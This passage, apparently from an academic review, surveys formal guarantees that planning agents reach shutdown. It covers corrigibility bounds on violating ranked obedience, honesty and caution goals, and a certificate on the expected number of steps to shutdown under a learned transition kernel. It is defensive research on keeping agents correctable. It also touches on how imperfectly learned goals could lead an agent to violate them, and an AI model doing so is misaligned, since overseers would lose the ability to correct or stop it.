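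Planners also make errors. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansson and Wahlberg, 2026) shows that an agent trying to reach a terminal state quickly is certain to get there if its estimates of the remaining time are off by less than half a step everywhere. No larger error bound guarantees this in general. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) bounds the probability that an agent violates its separate, ranked goals for obedience, honesty and caution when it has learned them imperfectly. That result assumes a single transition kernel, and its conditions on the weights can all hold only if the discount factor is below 1/9, which excludes any agent that looks more than a step or so ahead.

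*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) uses the worst-case time to shutdown to prove that robust planning converges. If that time is at most $W$ from every state, each round of value iteration multiplies a suitably weighted measure of the error by at most $1 - 1/W$.

Akshay and colleagues come closest to a usable check. For a fixed policy, they compute the expected time to shutdown from each state under a learned kernel. Let $B$ be the longest of these times and $\eta$ the total error in the learned probabilities. On average, each step reduces the computed remaining time by one under the learned kernel and by at least $1 - B\eta$ under the true kernel. If $\eta < 1/B$, the policy reaches shutdown with certainty, in at most $B/(1-B\eta)$ steps on average. With $B = 20$ and $\eta = 0.02$, this bound is about 33 steps.

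The same argument covers every kernel within $\eta$ of the learned one, so a designer could compute a robust policy first and then check that it shuts down under all of them. The condition is strict and failed in three of the seven test problems, although the certificate was still valid in all seven. The certificate covers only the policy the designer checks, so another policy with the same robust value would need its own.
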